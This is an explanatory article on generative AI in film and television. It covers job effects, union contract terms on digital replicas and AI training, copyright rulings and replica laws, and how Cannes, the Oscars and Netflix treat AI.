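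The evidence that AI is replacing people is better for illustrators who work alone, because freelance image jobs fell by 17 per cent. Storyboard artists may be next, since Pao's company is already working with studios such as Disney on AI tools for storyboards, accounting and scheduling. These are mostly supporting jobs, and beginners can learn a lot from them.

Beginners across occupations seem to be struggling to find work. Meng and Chen cite a study that found a 19 per cent employment gap for Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Another study found a 12.4 per cent decline for those aged 22 to 24 and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy. Part of the 19 per cent gap also appeared before generative AI, and the gap shrinks once researchers account for education and resembles those around earlier recessions. Neither study is about film. They make it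 likely that studios will hire fewer trainees as they adopt AI, which del Toro's argument about apprenticeship depends on, but they don't show that this has happened.

Particle6 is a small counterexample. It offers entry-level placements in AI production, and in December it promoted one of its video editors to senior AI film-maker. People can evidently apprentice in this kind of work too, although it won't teach them to sculpt.

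### Half the labour

Jon Erwin, the director of *Young Washington*, thinks AI will create work. He told TheWrap at Cannes that AI had halved the time and budget for *The Old Stories: Moses*, his Amazon series starring Ben Kingsley. The first episode took three months instead of six, and the shoot took a week. The halving is his estimate, since nobody made the same series without AI, and he also develops and teaches the software.

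Suppose a conventional series employs 200 people for six months, or 1,200 person-months of work, and an AI-assisted one needs half as much. An industry that makes ten series a year would then go from 12,000 person-months to 6,000. It would have to make 20 series a year to provide as much work as before. If it made 15, which would be an extraordinary boom, there would still be a quarter less work.

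The crew could do worse than that, because halving a series' budget may not halve its stars' pay. If a $40 million series spends $10 million on its stars and still pays them that much when its budget is cut to $20 million, the money for everything else falls from $30 million to $10 million. Output would have to triple to make up for it.

Cheaper production should increase output, since some films that were too expensive to make will become affordable. But viewers won't have twice as much time to watch, and a streaming company that saves $20 million can keep the money rather than spend it on more productions. Output was also falling before AI was widely used. The television network FX counted 599 scripted series in the United States in 2022 and 516 in 2023. FilmLA, which handles filming permits in Los Angeles, recorded about 37,000 days of location shooting in 2022 and 23,500 in 2024. These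 figures are too early to show how AI has affected output since, but they show no sign of the doubling that Erwin's method would require.

Erwin told TheWrap that AI is "the only way to bring jobs back to LA". He might be right even if the total amount of work falls. A producer who can generate a desert with AI has less reason to fly a crew to Morocco, and a foreign tax break is worth less on a smaller budget. But people can do this sort of work anywhere, and Particle6 does it in Britain.

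Suppose Los Angeles makes two of ten series, which gives its crews 2,400 person-months of work. If each series then needs half the labour, the city has to make four of the ten to keep the same amount of work. Crews elsewhere would drop from eight series to six, and from 9,600 person-months to 3,600. To bring any jobs back, Los Angeles would need a fifth series, which would leave crews elsewhere with 3,000 person-months.

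## Whether artists can control the use of their work and likeness

American film actors can now usually stop a studio from reusing a digital copy of them in a second film. But neither they nor screenwriters can stop the studio from licensing finished films and scripts for AI training. The actors' power comes from a union contract, which binds only employers that have signed it. Everyone else depends on copyright law, which courts have interpreted differently, and on a patchwork of newer statutes.

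### The writers' contract

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) ended its 2023 strike with a rule that stops studios from using AI drafts to cut writers' fees. WGA's *Know Your Rights* explains that AI doesn't count as a writer and that unpublished AI-generated text doesn't count as source material. A studio that hands a writer an AI-generated screenplay must therefore treat her as the screenplay's first writer, and it must also tell her that AI generated the text. She may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require her to.

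The guild won much less on AI training. Fortune (2023) reported that the studios had wanted to put off the issue of AI until 2026, and that nothing in the deal stopped them from training AI on scripts they owned. The guild only reserved its right to argue that such training breaks the contract or the law.

The 2026 agreement keeps the 2023 rules and adds that a company must tell the guild in writing if it licenses scripts to an outside firm, for money, to train an AI system that is commercially available to the public (WGA, 2026). The guild can then ask to meet about the licence, "including remuneration, if any". It cannot veto the licence, and the agreement sets no payment for writers.

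Studios can also avoid the duty to disclose fairly easily. They don't have to tell anyone if they train their own private system or license scripts to a sister company. The guild may have to keep what it learns at a meeting confidential, so its members might never find out the price of their scripts. The agreement runs until May 2030, so they will probably have to wait until then for better terms.

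### One scan, two films

SAG-AFTRA won actors much firmer rules on digital replicas. Suppose a studio hires an actor for a thriller at $2,000 a day and wants to scan her. *Digital Replicas 101*, the union's guide to the 2023 contract, sets out most of what follows.

A studio that wants to scan a performer must give her at least 48 hours' notice, or tell her when it hires her if that is later. The clause in her contract requesting the scan must be conspicuous, and she must sign or initial it separately. Since the 2026 contract, the studio must also be able to state a reason for the scan, though it doesn't have to volunteer it.

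An actor can refuse to be scanned, but the studio can then refuse to hire her, as SAG-AFTRA concedes in its answers to members. If she agrees, the scanning counts as work. If she has no other paid work on the film that day, she gets a full day's pay, or $2,000.

Now the studio wants the replica to appear in a scene of the thriller that she didn't perform. The studio must describe the scene in reasonable detail, get her consent, and honestly estimate how many days she would have worked. For three days, it normally owes her $6,000, unless her existing fee already covers them. She also earns residuals, the payments actors get when a film is shown again, as if she had done the work herself.

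A year later, the studio wants the scan for an unrelated horror film. According to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024), the studio legally owns the scan but can't use it in this film without telling her what the replica will do and getting her consent again. A line in the thriller contract that allowed "any future project" would not count as consent. The studio could have asked at the start only if both films had belonged to a planned series, such as a trilogy, and it had identified the second film, described the use and employed her on it.

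Her pay for the horror film is negotiable down to the union's daily minimum, with no formula like the one for the thriller. If that minimum is $1,250, the studio could open with an offer well below her usual rate. But she can turn it down for any reason, and the studio must then hire her in person or cast someone else. If she accepts, she gets the same residuals as for a live performance.

A performer has the least bargaining power when a studio first scans her. By the second film, the studio wants her in particular, so she can negotiate. If she has died by then, the studio must ask her estate, whoever else controls the rights to her likeness, or the union for permission.

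The consent requirement has a significant exception for replicas made without an actor's participation and used in films she didn't work on. The studio doesn't need consent if the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, would cover the use. The guide's examples include satire, docudrama and biography, so a studio might be able to put a replica of her in a film about her own life without asking her.

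### What actors gained in 2026

SAG-AFTRA's members ratified a new four-year contract on 4 June 2026. The vote was 91.42 per cent in favour (SAG-AFTRA, *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*, 2026). Turnout was only about 19 per cent (Dalton, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, 2026), so roughly one in six eligible members voted for the contract. The main changes below come from the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

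| What the studio does | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a replica from ordinary film footage, without a scan | Unclear | Same protections as for a scan |
| Uses a replica to dub an actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for films that start shooting from July 2027 |
| Alters a performance but keeps to what was "scripted" | No consent needed | Same, but only a script the actor had by her last day on the scene counts |
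| Uses a replica that it did not make | Consent needed, pay open to negotiation | Consent needed, with a daily minimum and residuals |
| Licenses performances to an outside company for AI training | No duty to tell the union | Written notice, and a meeting on request |

The first change is probably the most important. Software can build a convincing face from the footage of a normal shoot, so an actor who declined a scan could otherwise have been replicated anyway and had fewer rights over the replica. The change to the meaning of "scripted" prevents a studio from writing a new scene after the actor has finished filming and claiming that it is only following the script.

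The new contract also bars studios from using a replica during a strike if the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work. Without that rule, a studio might have kept filming with replicas of striking actors. A studio that sells a replica remains responsible for how the buyer uses it, unless the union approves the buyer and the buyer accepts the same obligations in writing.

Producers can still alter a performance without asking the actor when the purpose is, for example, continuity, noise reduction or a film's rating. That appears to cover the kind of work Scott Mann's company did on the swearing in *Fall*. For crowd scenes, the contract requires studios to hire background actors up to a set number on each production, after which they can use replicas.

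### When nobody owns the face

Unlike a replica of an actor, a synthetic performer such as Tilly Norwood gives the union no member to defend, so the 2023 contract required only that a studio notify the union and bargain before using one. Under the contract's rule for composites, a studio that asks a program for "eyes like" a named actor's, and gets a face with recognisably similar eyes, needs that actor's consent. The union would have trouble enforcing this rule without seeing the prompt.

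In 2026 the studios also agreed that they don't intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the studios and the union left this phrase undefined. But a studio must show that the synthetic performer is better for the purpose than both a real actor in person and a replica of one. If a stunt is too dangerous for anyone to perform, for example, the union can ask why the studio doesn't use a replica of a real actor, whom it would have to pay.

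The studios rejected a simpler proposal, known as the "Tilly Tax", under which they would have paid the union what a human actor would have earned. The union got arbitration instead, with damages that may exceed that amount. That matters because a studio that saved $20,000 by not hiring an actor would have little reason to obey if it could lose only $20,000 in arbitration. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects each dispute to take about a month, and he thinks the delay and uncertainty will deter studios. They may, but a studio planning a long series with a synthetic lead can tolerate a month's delay.

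The contract's definition may leave a bigger gap, because it covers only a synthetic performer that no real person voices. A studio that gave AI-generated faces the voices of union actors, as Darren Aronofsky's series did, could argue that its characters were not "synthetics", even though nobody was filmed.

### Other union deals

Advertisers have accepted a stronger rule on AI training than the film studios have. According to SAG-AFTRA, the union's commercials contract bars companies from training AI on performers' data without the performers' consent, and requires them to pay one and a half times the normal session fee to generate a performance with a replica. Advertisers give up less by agreeing to the training rule, because they rarely own a library of films that an AI company would pay for.

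British actors are getting terms on digital replicas close to the American ones. In November 2026 the performers' union Equity reached a three-year deal with Pact, the trade body for British producers. *Actors in UK to get more rights over their 'digital replicas'* (Cedar News, 2026) reports that producers would need permission for each project, rather than "blanket consent", and could not use replicas during a strike where consent is required. *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (Creamer, 2026) reports that almost 8,000 members could vote on the offer in a ballot that closed on 30 November. In June, Equity members in Welsh-language television had approved a deal that requires informed consent for digital recreations, according to *Equity agrees major new television deal in Wales on pay and AI* (Morning Star).

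### Whether training breaks copyright

Illustrators, novelists and most musicians have no such contract with an AI company, so they rely on copyright. Copyright lets its owner control copying, so the dispute is over whether the law excuses the copies engineers make for training.

In the United States, the main defense for copying without permission is fair use. A judge considers the purpose of the use, the kind of work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. A use is more likely to qualify if it is "transformative", meaning that it creates something with a new purpose. In three 2025 rulings, courts applied this test to AI and reached different results.

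In February, a federal court in Delaware ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on Thomson Reuters' summaries of court decisions. The tool competed directly with Thomson Reuters' own product and didn't generate new writing, so the case is a poor guide to how courts will rule on image generators.

In June, Judge William Alsup in San Francisco ruled in a lawsuit by authors against Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots. He found that training on books was fair use because it was highly transformative, and compared it to teaching schoolchildren to write. He also allowed the company to scan printed books it had bought. But he refused to excuse Anthropic for downloading millions of pirated books and keeping them in a permanent library.

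Two days later, in the same courthouse, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against another group of authors, but on much narrower grounds. He thought training without permission would be illegal in many cases, because AI could flood the market with competing books and destroy the incentive to write them. These authors lost because they had presented almost no evidence of that harm. Alsup had explicitly rejected Chhabria's reasoning, which is a legal version of the argument that an AI company differs from an art student because of its scale.

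Neither judge's view binds other courts, and the argument has continued. The Writers Guild says it joined two briefs in late October 2026 supporting *The New York Times* against Microsoft and OpenAI, one of them with the unions for actors, directors and musicians.

### What Anthropic paid for

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over its pirated books, and in September 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. The settlement covered about 482,000 books, or roughly $3,100 each before legal fees. For ordinary trade books, authors would normally split that with their publishers. Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files.

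Anthropic paid the settlement because of how it got the books. Alsup had already ruled that training on them was legal, so the settlement doesn't prove that AI companies must pay for training data, although many people thought it did. By his reasoning, Anthropic could have bought one copy of each book at $20, for a total of less than $10 million, and owed the authors nothing more.

The agreement covered only past conduct, so it did not license future training. Authors could still sue over the output of Anthropic's systems. The agreement also set no precedent, since no higher court had reviewed the ruling behind it. Many writers whose books Anthropic had pirated got nothing, because the agreement excluded books whose owners had not registered their copyright in time.

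Film is slightly different because American law separately restricts breaking the encryption on discs, so a company can't simply buy a Blu-ray of *Pan's Labyrinth* and copy it. But trailers, stills and clips are all over the internet without that encryption.

### Darth Vader on request

The film studios have focused on what AI systems produce, which is easier to show to a judge. Disney and Universal sued the image company Midjourney in June 2025 and submitted pages of generated pictures of Darth Vader, the Minions and other characters. Warner Bros. Discovery sued Midjourney in September over Superman, Batman and others, and the three companies together sued MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo. Midjourney replied that its training was fair use. By the end of 2025, no court had ruled on that question in any of these cases.

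The studios have an advantage over most artists because copyright protects a distinctive, recognisable character such as Darth Vader, but not a style. An illustrator known for soft watercolour forests has no claim to that style, even if a program obviously learned it from her. Even so, a group of illustrators who sued Stability AI, Midjourney and others in 2023 persuaded a judge the following year to let their main copyright claims go forward.

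Del Toro is better placed than she is, because he owns *Pan's Labyrinth*. If a program produced a recognisable Pale Man, he could probably sue over it himself. Someone who designed a creature as a studio employee normally could not, because the studio would own the design and decide whether to sue or license it.

### Two courts and a set of numbers

British and German courts have disagreed about whether a trained system contains copies of the works it learned from. In November 2025 the High Court in London largely rejected the photo agency Getty Images' claim against Stability AI. Getty had dropped its main complaint about training because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain. It argued instead that Stability was bringing an "infringing copy" into the country, but the judge disagreed because the system held learned numbers, not the photographs. Getty won only a small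 part of the case, about old versions of the system that had reproduced its watermark.

A week later, a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs when given simple prompts. The court decided that lyrics the system can repeat are stored in its parameters, and that storing them there counts as copying. OpenAI could still appeal.

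The rulings can be reconciled because GEMA could make the program recite its songs, while Getty had no comparable evidence that the system had memorised its pictures. An artist therefore has a better case if the program will reproduce her work almost exactly, which usually means that the work is famous enough to appear in the training data many times. The London case also suggests that British copyright law gives British artists very little control over training if a company can avoid that law by training its system abroad.

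### Licences that companies sign

Copyright owners have started licensing their work to AI companies. The film company Lionsgate let the AI firm Runway train a private system on its library in September 2024. In December 2025, Disney agreed to let users of OpenAI's video app Sora generate clips with more than 200 of its characters. The agreement excluded actors' faces and voices, so the unions' work on replicas seems to have had some effect. The people who designed the characters had no similar protection. Disney was suing one AI company at the time while licensing its characters to another, which suggests that it objected mainly to the lack of payment.

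The Lionsgate deal shows how limited the unions' new right to notice is. Runway was building a system for Lionsgate's own use, not for the public, so a studio that signed such a deal today would apparently not have to tell either union.

In music, Universal settled its lawsuit against Udio in October 2025 and agreed to develop a licensed service with it. Warner made deals with both Udio and Suno the next month. The companies promised that artists could choose whether to take part, and Warner said this choice covered the use of their names, likenesses, voices and compositions in new AI songs. That gives a singer some control over imitations of her, but a session drummer has no recognisable voice or name to withhold. The musicians' union has sued over these licences.

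SAG-AFTRA's contract with record companies has a similar gap. According to the terms SAG-AFTRA published, a label must get a singer's consent for each project before releasing a recording with a digital replica of her voice. This clause stops a label from releasing a fake duet without her consent, but it does not cover licensing her old recordings for AI training.

Famous performers can sell permission directly. Michael Caine licensed his voice to the AI company ElevenLabs in November 2025.

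### Laws on replicas

The United States has no general federal law against copying a person's face or voice. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. It doesn't cover other uses of a replica, such as putting an actor's likeness in an insurance advertisement. The NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in April 2025, would cover such uses by giving everyone a right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness.

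Some states have gone further. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects voices as well as faces and can apply to companies whose software is mainly designed to make unauthorised copies of them. Since January 2025, California has barred enforcement of contract clauses that let a digital replica do work the performer could have done in person, if the clause is vague about how the replica will be used and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union representing her. A second California law requires the heirs' consent for digital replicas of dead performers. A New York law passed in December 2025 requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, with a fine of $1,000 for a first offence.

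Britain has no specific right of this kind. On 30 November 2026, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and other actors asked the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, to create "personality rights" that would let people object to unauthorised replicas. Their letter, quoted in Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026), reads, "Currently, there are no protections in place."

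That is an exaggeration, because celebrities in Britain can sue over false endorsements, and data protection law can apply to a scan of someone's face. In its own petition on Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers*, Equity complains that the authorities don't enforce existing copyright and data protection law. But none of these laws was written for replicas, and a little-known actor would struggle to prove that the public thought she had endorsed anything.

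The proposal would cover mannerisms and movement as well as faces and voices. This creates a difficulty, because actors copy people's mannerisms and movements whenever they play a living person. Parliament would have to protect McKellen from a machine that moves like him without stopping a human comedian from doing an impression of him.

The European Union has no single law on replicas either, though its AI Act requires labels on deepfakes. China is ahead of Britain and the EU here. Its Civil Code, in force since 2021, forbids using technology to fake someone's likeness without consent, and protects the voice similarly. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court applied the code in favor of a voice actor whose recordings a media company had given to a software developer, which used them to make a synthetic voice. The court ruled that owning the recordings didn't give the media company the right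 to let others clone the voice, and awarded the actor 250,000 yuan (about $35,000). American musicians are making a similar argument against their labels.

### Laws on training

The EU has the clearest rule on training AI. Since 2019, its copyright law has let companies copy lawfully accessible works to analyse them, unless the owner has reserved that right in machine-readable form. Lawyers still dispute how far this covers generative AI. The AI Act also requires developers to have a policy for respecting such reservations and to publish a summary of their training data.

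This opt-out is hard to use and falls short of the permission in advance that the campaigns want. Del Toro could put a reservation on his own website, but it would do little about stills from *Pan's Labyrinth* on thousands of fan pages. The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had included one of his pictures in a set of training data. The website of the agency selling the picture had a written ban on automated copying, but an appeal court in Hamburg ruled against him in December 2025, partly because he hadn't shown that machines could read the ban when LAION copied the picture in 2021. The rules may still change, since the EU has held a consultation on copyright and generative AI, which the Writers Guild answered in November 2026.

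British law allows data mining without permission only for non-commercial research. In 2024, ministers proposed a broader exception that would let rights holders opt out, and artists protested. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required the government to report on the question but did not change the copyright rules.

No American statute specifies whether AI developers need permission to train on copyrighted work. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a general description of their training data. AB 412, a California bill, would also require them to tell copyright owners how they had used the owners' material. A 2024 bill in Congress would have made developers disclose every copyrighted work they had used, but it expired without passing.

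### The illustrator's case

Of the campaigns' three demands, consent for replicas is now the best protected, at least for actors working under a union contract. They know who has their scans, the studio has to ask them before reusing the scans, and their union can take the studio to arbitration. Disclosure is the second best protected, since writers are told when a studio gives them AI text and some developers have to describe their training data, but audiences still have no general right to know how a film was made. Artists have the least protection against the use of their work for AI training, where even the unions have won little more than notice from the studios.

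A freelance illustrator has none of the actor's advantages. Copyright won't protect her style if a program starts imitating it. She could challenge the training, but she would have to show that the company had copied her pictures, and a published summary of a huge data set is unlikely to mention them. An American illustrator must also register her copyright before she can sue, and if she registers only after the copying began, she generally can't claim the damages set by statute that make a lawsuit affordable.

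Winning a lawsuit might not help an artist much. A court can order a company to pay her or delete its copies of her pictures, but engineers can't reliably remove her influence from a system without retraining it, and a judge is unlikely to order that for the sake of a few drawings. A refusal that companies must respect before they start training would suit her best, but she can get that now only if she states it in the machine-readable form Europe requires, on every site that shows her pictures, before anyone copies them.

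## Whether refusing AI changes what the film industry does

On 12 May 2026 del Toro complained in Cannes that "they" tell people resistance is useless, and Demi Moore told reporters that people will lose the fight against AI. Both could be right, because neither said what winning would mean. Opponents might hope to stop film-makers from using generative AI, to limit what studios may do with it, or to keep a place for films made without it. They have almost certainly failed to stop film-makers from using it. They have won some limits, and films made without it still have a place, though that place is much safer for del Toro than for an unknown director.

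### Why Sora closed

The end of Sora, OpenAI's video app, looked like a defeat for generative AI. OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close the app, six months after launching it. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives the closing dates as 26 April for the app and 24 September for the version that other companies could build into their products. The licence for Disney's characters ended too. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Disney had also agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, but that no money changed hands.

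OpenAI explained that it closed Sora because the app used a lot of computing power, which all the leading AI companies were short of, and because it wanted to concentrate on products for businesses. This had little to do with artists. The public was also losing interest, with downloads down 45 per cent by January. CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app* reports that the company kept ChatGPT's image generator. It would presumably have closed that as well if it had been giving in to illustrators.

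Protest changed Sora while it was running, but OpenAI closed it mainly for business reasons. AP (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted videos of public figures such as Michael Jackson and Martin Luther King Jr. only after an outcry from family estates and an actors' union.

### What was for sale at Cannes

Companies were selling AI all over Cannes during the festival. Marché du Film (2026), the festival's film market, advertised an innovation area of more than 1,000 square metres and a second edition of its invitation-only AI summit. In *Cannes Market Goes Beyond Film Sales With AI, Creator Economy Focus* (Roxborough, 2026), the market's director, Guillaume Esmiol, fondly recalled a start-up that wanted to be "the Pixar of the AI era" and said his job was to explain the technology and address people's fears.

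Producers were trying to sell several films made partly or mostly with AI. Film Stories' *Cannes 2026 and the unanswered question about AI in cinema* (2026) describes *Bitcoin: Killing Satoshi*, a thriller by *The Bourne Identity* director Doug Liman that uses AI for lighting and backdrops. Its makers say it cost $70 million instead of $300 million. The makers of *Hell Grind*, an action fantasy, claim to have spent $500,000 instead of $50 million. These savings are probably exaggerated, because it seems unlikely that anyone would pay $50 million for *Hell Grind*. TheWrap reported steady interest from buyers in Liman's film, but neither outlet reported a sale.

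The French director Xavier Gens has a more believable estimate, since he has already made one such film without AI. The visual effects for *Under Paris* (2024), his Netflix hit about a shark in the Seine, cost €4 million and took about a year. Gens told Halliwell and Murray of Reuters that with AI he could do the same work for €2 million in three months. He is planning a sequel, which will test this estimate.

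Interest in making AI films is growing quickly. The World AI Film Festival in Cannes in April attracted 5,000 entries, up from 1,000 at its first edition in Nice a year earlier, according to Euro Connect News (2026). Attendance at AI on the Lot, an annual conference in the Los Angeles area, grew from 600 to 1,200, and its organizers expected 2,000 people in June 2026. These numbers measure interest in making AI films or learning about the software, not in watching the results, but they still leave very little hope of stopping the technology.

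Some industry leaders also favour AI. David Ellison, the head of Paramount, has said he wants the studio to "embrace AI" to cut costs. In September the artistic director of the Venice festival called AI an "extraordinary" tool that film-makers should use to serve creators, according to Satellifacts' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026).

### The Cannes rule

Limiting AI is a more realistic aim, and many people believe that Cannes has adopted a strict limit. Film Stories refers to "new Cannes rules" that bar film-makers who use certain kinds of AI from the competition. *Cannes Drew the Line on AI Films*, a blog post by the AI film-maker Boorghani, gives a more detailed version, in which a film is ineligible if generative AI drives its script, images or main performances.

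Both seem to describe remarks by the festival's president, Iris Knobloch, at a press conference in Paris on 9 April. Brăteanu's *The Cannes Film Festival will not allow artificial intelligence to influence cinematography* reports that Knobloch said the festival refused to let AI dictate the industry's norms, and that AI can imitate but will never feel. This statement of principle doesn't specify which films may enter.

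The festival's written rules do not mention AI. The Festival de Cannes' *2026 Regulations Official Selection feature films* (2025), issued months before Knobloch spoke, has 14 articles on matters such as subtitles, insurance and French cinema releases. The version on its website, *Feature Films in Official Selection*, has the same 14. During the festival, an AP report in Newsday (2026) said Cannes was issuing no decrees against AI "for now".

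Halliwell and Murray's account is probably the most accurate. They write that there is no outright ban, but that the organisers say a film "primarily driven by generative AI" can't compete for the Palme d'Or, the main prize. The written rules allow this without a specific rule against AI, because Article 2 gives the festival sole discretion over what it shows.

Cannes organisers have described the practice to reporters, but nobody has published a definition of "primarily". *Bitcoin: Killing Satoshi*, which has human actors in front of generated backdrops, could be judged either way. No one has named a film that Cannes rejected for this reason. The selectors could also quietly drop the practice if a director they admire brought them a largely generated film. Thierry Frémaux, who leads the selection, said in a March interview that AI will become "normalized and integrated just like other technologies"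 (Keslassy, 2026, *Cannes Chief Thierry Frémaux on Hollywood Cutbacks, Festival Politics and Industry Upheaval*).

The practice may still influence producers. The American Academy changed its rules in 2026 so that a film that isn't in English can qualify for the international Oscar by winning the Palme d'Or. A producer who relies heavily on AI to make such a film therefore risks losing a chance at both prizes.

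### What the Oscars require

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, has clearer rules. Its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026), announced on 1 May, covers films released that year. Only roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent" can compete for acting awards, and screenplays must be "human-authored". The Academy can also ask a production for more information about its use of generative AI.

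The acting rule excludes Tilly Norwood, a character whose Instagram account posted "Can't wait to go to the Oscars!" in March (NPR, *Academy announces major overhaul to rules*, 2026). Anger over Norwood probably helped bring about the rule, though the Academy didn't name her as the reason. The AI version of Val Kilmer is a harder case because his estate consented but he never shot his scenes. When asked about it, the Academy's chief executive, Bill Kramer, said the Academy would review such performances "on a case-by-case basis" (Euronews, 2026).

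The Academy is much more relaxed about everything else. It says AI tools "neither help nor harm" a film's chances, and it has compared AI with sound, colour and CGI, much as Peter Jackson does. Binns and Thomas (2026), in *Most mainstream films already use AI*, point out that the rules don't ban generative AI and that they leave voters to judge whether people directed the creative work.

This arrangement offers little to the people del Toro worries about most. The Academy announced no human-only rule for production design, costumes, or make-up and hairstyling, the categories in which *Frankenstein* won. A designer who generated half the sets with AI could apparently still compete, though voters might object. The Academy's explicit protections cover actors and writers, whose unions had been on strike over AI in 2023.

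The rules also influence only people who want an Oscar. A studio hoping for an acting nomination has to cast a person, but a company making cheap thrillers for a streaming service was never going to get one, so it loses nothing by ignoring the rule.

### Netflix pays for both

Netflix has paid for del Toro's recent handmade films, and it also uses generative AI. In July 2025 its co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, told investors that the makers of *The Eternaut*, an Argentine science-fiction series, had used it to show a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. He said this was the first finished generative AI footage in a Netflix original, that the team had completed it ten times faster than it could have with conventional effects, and that the shot would otherwise have been too expensive for the series' budget. If he was right about the money, no effects crew lost that job. Later that year Netflix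 told shareholders that the makers of *Happy Gilmore 2* had used generative AI to make characters look younger. David Fincher's *Cliff Booth*, which includes AI alterations, is also a Netflix film.

In its 2025 guidance, Netflix asks production companies to report planned uses of generative AI and to get approval before using it for sensitive purposes, such as creating main characters or copying performers. These limits seem designed mostly to avoid lawsuits and trouble with the unions, and they still allow scenes like the one in *The Eternaut*.

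Netflix can respect del Toro's wishes on his own films and use AI on others. It sells subscriptions to people with very different tastes, and a director who insists on real sets and whose designers win Oscars is good for its reputation. Sarandos therefore had no need to feel awkward when he introduced del Toro at the BFI dinner in June 2026.

Del Toro's refusal therefore affects little beyond the films he makes. It gives work to the sculptors and painters he hires, which matters a good deal to them, but protecting only his own sets is the easiest concession for a studio to make. He could try to get more, perhaps by refusing to make another film for Netflix unless it promised to keep hiring trainees on its effects crews. There is no public sign that he has tried, and Netflix might well say no.

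### Films that advertise the absence of AI

Some productions now say in their credits that they did not use AI. The credits of the horror film *Heretic* (2024), by Scott Beck and Bryan Woods, include the line "No generative AI was used in the making of this film." Those of Vince Gilligan's television series *Pluribus* (2025) include "This show was made by humans." Such a line may also be good advertising, since people tend to rate a work lower when they think AI made it.

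However, nobody checks these credits, whereas organic food labels work fairly well because inspectors visit farms. A large film has dozens of contractors, and someone removing a cable from a shot may use an AI program without telling the director. Scott Mann told TheWrap that many people in film are reluctant to admit they use AI.

Frémaux used the word "organic" before the festival, when he predicted that the spread of AI might lead to more films and festivals that avoid it entirely. Screen Daily reports that he called *Apocalypse Now* the last organic film, because every helicopter in it was real. *Pan's Labyrinth*, which has digital effects, isn't organic by that standard.

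A useful "no AI" label would need a definition, and del Toro has given more than one. He told Reuters at Cannes that it was "dishonest" to put everything under the name AI, and that a proper discussion has to separate generative AI from its other functions. But he banned all AI from the 3D conversion. A director may reasonably be stricter with himself than with others, but audiences need to know whether a "no AI" credit excludes all AI or only generative AI.

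Animation festivals have gone furthest in refusing AI. In November 2026 the Manchester Animation Festival in England announced a ban on generative AI films, starting with its 2027 call for entries (Lang, 2026, *Manchester Animation Festival Bans GenAI Films, Awards ‘In Waves’*). Its short film award can qualify a winner for the Oscars, so the ban has some practical effect. A week later, Gaur (2026), in *Annecy, Ottawa, Manchester Programmers Weigh In On GenAI*, asked programmers at three festivals what limits they set on generative AI. Annecy, the best-known of the three, had been under pressure since June. Choppin (2026), in *Festival d'Annecy 2026*, reports that Les Intervales, an association that campaigns against abuse and discrimination, had published an open letter asking the festival to take a position on generative AI.

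Protest has also led to the cancellation of at least one screening. In June 2024 the Prince Charles Cinema in London called off the premiere of *The Last Screenwriter*, a film with a script credited to ChatGPT, after customers complained. The director, Peter Luisi, then released the film free online, so people could still see it.

This is a modest success, but it may last, because a festival or cinema needs only enough film-makers and customers who want the same thing, not the agreement of the whole industry.

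### Refusing without del Toro's power

Del Toro could keep AI out of the 3D *Pan's Labyrinth* because he owns the film and was willing to accept a much higher cost. Few directors are in that position. Elisha Karmitz, who runs the French film company MK2, told Reuters he didn't know whether AI would give anyone an advantage, but was fairly sure that "just rejecting AI by principle would give a disadvantage".

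In an example based on Gens's figures, a new director has €10 million for a monster film, including €4 million for effects. If AI could halve the cost of the effects, refusing it would cost €2 million, a fifth of the budget. The producer could ask her to cut half the effects, or hire another director who doesn't object to AI. The Directors Guild's 2023 contract required studios to consult the director before using generative AI for creative elements, but did not give the director a veto.

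Refusing AI costs much less on a film that needs few effects. *Heretic* was cheap by Hollywood standards and consists largely of three people talking in a house. Its directors gave up very little by avoiding generative AI, though that doesn't make their no-AI credit insincere. The pressure to use AI is greatest on people who want to make fantasy films on small budgets. Del Toro was in that position in 2006, and the next director in it will have a harder time doing what he did.

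Rules that cover everybody would help an unknown screenwriter more than del Toro's example does. The Writers Guild contract, for instance, lets her decline to use AI.

### Whether the speech changed anything

There is no evidence that del Toro's speech at Cannes changed any company's or festival's policy. The speech can't have caused the two best-known measures, since Knobloch spoke more than a month earlier and the Academy announced its rules 11 days earlier. Soderbergh's Lennon documentary, which uses AI images, premiered at the same festival four days after the speech.

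The festival's later behaviour is no more encouraging. In a long interview about the 2026 edition, which the festival republished as *Thierry Frémaux reflects on the 79th edition in an interview with Variety* (2026), Frémaux discussed prizes, politics, Netflix and the missing Hollywood stars, but neither he nor the interviewer brought up AI or del Toro's speech. Festival de Cannes' *Regulations 2027 La Cinef* (2026), the rules for next year's student films, has no clause on AI. In November, Festival de Cannes' *Submission for films for the 2027 Official Selection is now open!* invited entries without mentioning AI.

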